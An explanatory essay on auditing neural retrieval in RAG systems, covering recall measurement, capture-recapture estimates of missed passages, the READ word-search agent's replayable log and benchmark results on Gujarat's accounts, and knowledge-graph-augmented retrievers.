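Word-level explanations and autoencoder features recover some of the reasons a neural retriever returns a passage. But they are much better at explaining why it returned a passage than at finding one it missed.

An operator can't see from the displayed passages what the retriever missed, but can estimate how often it misses the right passage, usually by measuring recall. Suppose the council's staff mark the right passage for each of 200 past questions, and the retriever puts it in the top five for 184 of them. Its recall@5 is 92%, and with 200 questions the true figure probably lies between 87% and 95%. The council can compare this with the recall of other retrievers and measure it again after every change.

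Such a figure measures the system's overall performance, so the resident cannot tell from it whether "renew dog licence" is one of the 8%. It also depends on the labels. If the council's staff used the same search page to find the right passages, they would have marked few of those it tends to miss, and the measured recall would be too high.

A second retriever can help estimate how many relevant pages a single search missed. Suppose a member of staff reads the top 20 results from each of the dense retriever and BM25 for a question about dog licences. The dense list contains 12 relevant pages and the BM25 list contains 10, with 8 on both lists, so the two searches found 14 different relevant pages. BM25 found 8 of the dense retriever's 12, or two thirds. If its 10 pages are also two thirds of all the relevant pages, there are about 15 in total, and both methods missed about one. Ecologists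 use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate assumes that the two retrievers miss pages independently. Both have trouble finding pages that a scanner has garbled, so the real number of missing pages is likely to be higher. But the method doesn't require anyone to explain either score, and it gives the staff a few pages that one retriever missed.

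It is less clear how to tell the reader. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one of each pair deliberately poor, and asked which they trusted more, first without explanations and then with one beside each answer. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. Explanations that named topics the poor answer had left out moved workers from the poor answer to the better one in 19 of 100 comparisons, and links from each statement to its source did so in 27 of 100. The workers often preferred a poor answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

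The researchers could name the missing topics because they had produced the poor answers from passages that covered only one aspect of the question. A system in real use would first have to detect what its search had missed.

### A search log that anyone can replay

Some researchers argue that the remedy is to do without embeddings. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) present READ, an agent that searches a document for words and then opens the lines it selects. TwoSpoon, which employs or is affiliated with all three researchers, paid for the study. They tested READ on one document, the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat for 2024–25, using 51 questions they wrote themselves.

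The document is hard for dense retrieval. About 87% of its lines are table rows, and thousands of the numbers look alike. Amounts are in lakh (100,000 rupees) or crore (10 million rupees), and the heading that gives the unit is typically 13 lines above the number. If a chunk boundary separates the two, the amount could be misread by a factor of 100. Tamang and colleagues therefore built a chunking program for the dense retriever that copies the headings into each chunk. This almost eliminated chunks without a unit, but about 28% of the chunks with numbers still did not show which year the numbers were for.

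READ's language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could list the files, view the headings, search for lines containing certain words, and read up to 400 lines at a time. The other systems used the same model to write their answers:

| System | Correct answers | Answers with every figure in the retrieved text | Failures where the evidence never reached the model | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 58.8% | 58.0% | 4 | $0.058 |
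| READ with simpler word matching | 66.7% | 60.4% | 6 | $0.043 |
| BM25 | 51.0% | 67.3% | 7 | $0.020 |
| Dense and BM25 merged, then reranked | 29.4% | 72.0% | 15 | $0.022 |
| Agent with a dense search tool | 27.5% | 42.6% | 5 | $0.050 |
| Dense retrieval, top 8 chunks | 15.7% | 47.9% | 13 | $0.023 |

Dense retrieval rose to 35.3% with 16 chunks instead of 8, still significantly below READ. READ did not significantly beat BM25. Of the 22 questions that only one of them got right, READ got 13 and BM25 got 9. With so few questions, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more, so this does not show that the two are equally good. The agent with a dense search tool did much worse than READ, which suggests that READ's advantage came from searching by words and not from searching repeatedly.

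The researchers acknowledge a further weakness: an earlier set of 25 questions showed no significant difference between any two systems, and they then added questions on neglected topics, knowing that these were likely to be hard for chunk-based search. The results also come from one document full of numbers, and they are weak evidence about collections like the council's, where the main difficulty is that passage B uses different words.

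READ's main attraction for an auditor is its log. The same search or reading command always returns the same lines from the same document, so anyone can rerun the commands and see exactly which lines the model received. Tamang and colleagues published the line numbers for every answer in the study. If the council used such an agent, the log might show that it searched for "dog licence", found lines in A and C, opened A and stopped. B would then be missing because the agent never searched for "hound" or "permit" and never opened B. An auditor could try those searches next.

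The log does not show why the model searched for "dog licence" and not "pet permit", why it opened A before C, or why it stopped there. Replaying the commands repeats the search but not the model's decisions, and the model could choose other words in a new run. READ has moved the choice of evidence from a similarity score to a language model, so the objection that RAG only moves the opacity applies here too. The search is still easier to inspect, because a person can read the search words and judge whether they were sensible without knowing how the model chose them.

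A dense retriever can also have a replayable log if the operator keeps the query, the model version and the index. Each entry would come with only a number, though, whereas each line from a word search shows why it matched.

A complete log does not guarantee a well-supported answer either. In 42% of READ's answers, at least one figure did not appear in the lines it had read. Some of these figures may be correct sums, since several questions asked for a number that does not appear in the document, but the rate was lower for BM25.

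### Adding named concepts to a neural retriever

Saxena and Gaur want to keep the neural retriever and add symbols that people can read, such as the entries in a medical knowledge graph (a network of named concepts and the relations between them). They propose three designs, using a conversation between a patient and a clinician as the main example.

In one design, a program extracts named features from the conversation, such as "depressed mood" and "chronic insomnia", and uses them to shift the embeddings:

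q′ = q + αWφ(q)

d′ = d + βVφ(d)

Here q and d are the ordinary embeddings of the query and the document, and φ lists the named features of each. W and V are tables of learned numbers that turn features into directions, and α and β set the size of the shift. The retriever ranks documents by the cosine of q′ and d′. Multiplying out the top half of that cosine shows how much of it a person could read:

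q′ · d′ = q · d + αWφ(q) · d + βq · Vφ(d) + αβWφ(q) · Vφ(d)

The first term is the ordinary dense score. The next two multiply named features by an unnamed embedding, and only the last pairs a named feature of the query with a named feature of the document. An engineer could see which features the program extracted and remove one to test its effect, but most of the score could still come from the unreadable terms.

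Another design finds the query's concepts in a knowledge graph, follows one or two links to related concepts, and has a language model add these to the query. For the council, the path might run from "dog" to "pet" to "permit". A person can read this path, but in the basic version an ordinary dense retriever then does the search. Saxena and Gaur suggest training the walk through the graph and the ranking together, so that the path directly affects the order of the results.

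Their last design puts the retrieved passages in the order of an established clinical procedure, for example screening before diagnosis and diagnosis before treatment. The reason for this order is public, and a clinician can check it. But the procedure only reorders what the retriever has found, so it can't add a guideline the retriever missed. The supporting results are preliminary and come from one field, mental health risk assessment, so the designs are better understood as proposals than as tested systems.

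### Readable reasons or measured results

Advocates of keyword or symbolic retrieval are usually thinking of people who must account for a particular search. A financial auditor may have to show where a number came from, and a clinician may have to show that a recommendation followed the right steps. Average recall helps neither of them much if the disputed search failed.

Others can reply that readable passages and measured recall are enough. On this view, a reader needs to know whether the passages support the answer, and an operator needs to know how often the retriever misses something, but neither needs to understand the score. BM25 failed to find passage B even though its score is a readable sum. A council that chose a less accurate retriever because it could explain the failures would be giving residents worse answers in exchange for an explanation few of them would read. This argument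 is strong for everyday questions, but it depends on the operator measuring recall with labels that did not come from the same retriever.

Tamang and colleagues accept that combining dense and keyword retrieval still makes sense when questions and documents use different words. Their results suggest some care in how to do it, since merging dense and BM25 results into one list scored 29.4%, far below BM25 alone. An operator who needs an audit trail could keep the lists separate, use matching keywords to explain the results they can, and have a person read what only the dense retriever found.

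What a profession would accept depends on whether it wants a record of the search or the reasons for the ranking. Tamang and colleagues write that financial reporting requires an audit log, but they cite no rule or standard. Patent offices provide a clearer example. Anyone can rerun the Boolean queries in the Japan Patent Office's search reports, but the queries do not explain why an examiner chose those words. By that standard, READ's log is about as good as an examiner's. A full log could let others repeat a dense retriever's search, but if the profession also wanted to know why one document ranked above another, the operator could show only their scores.
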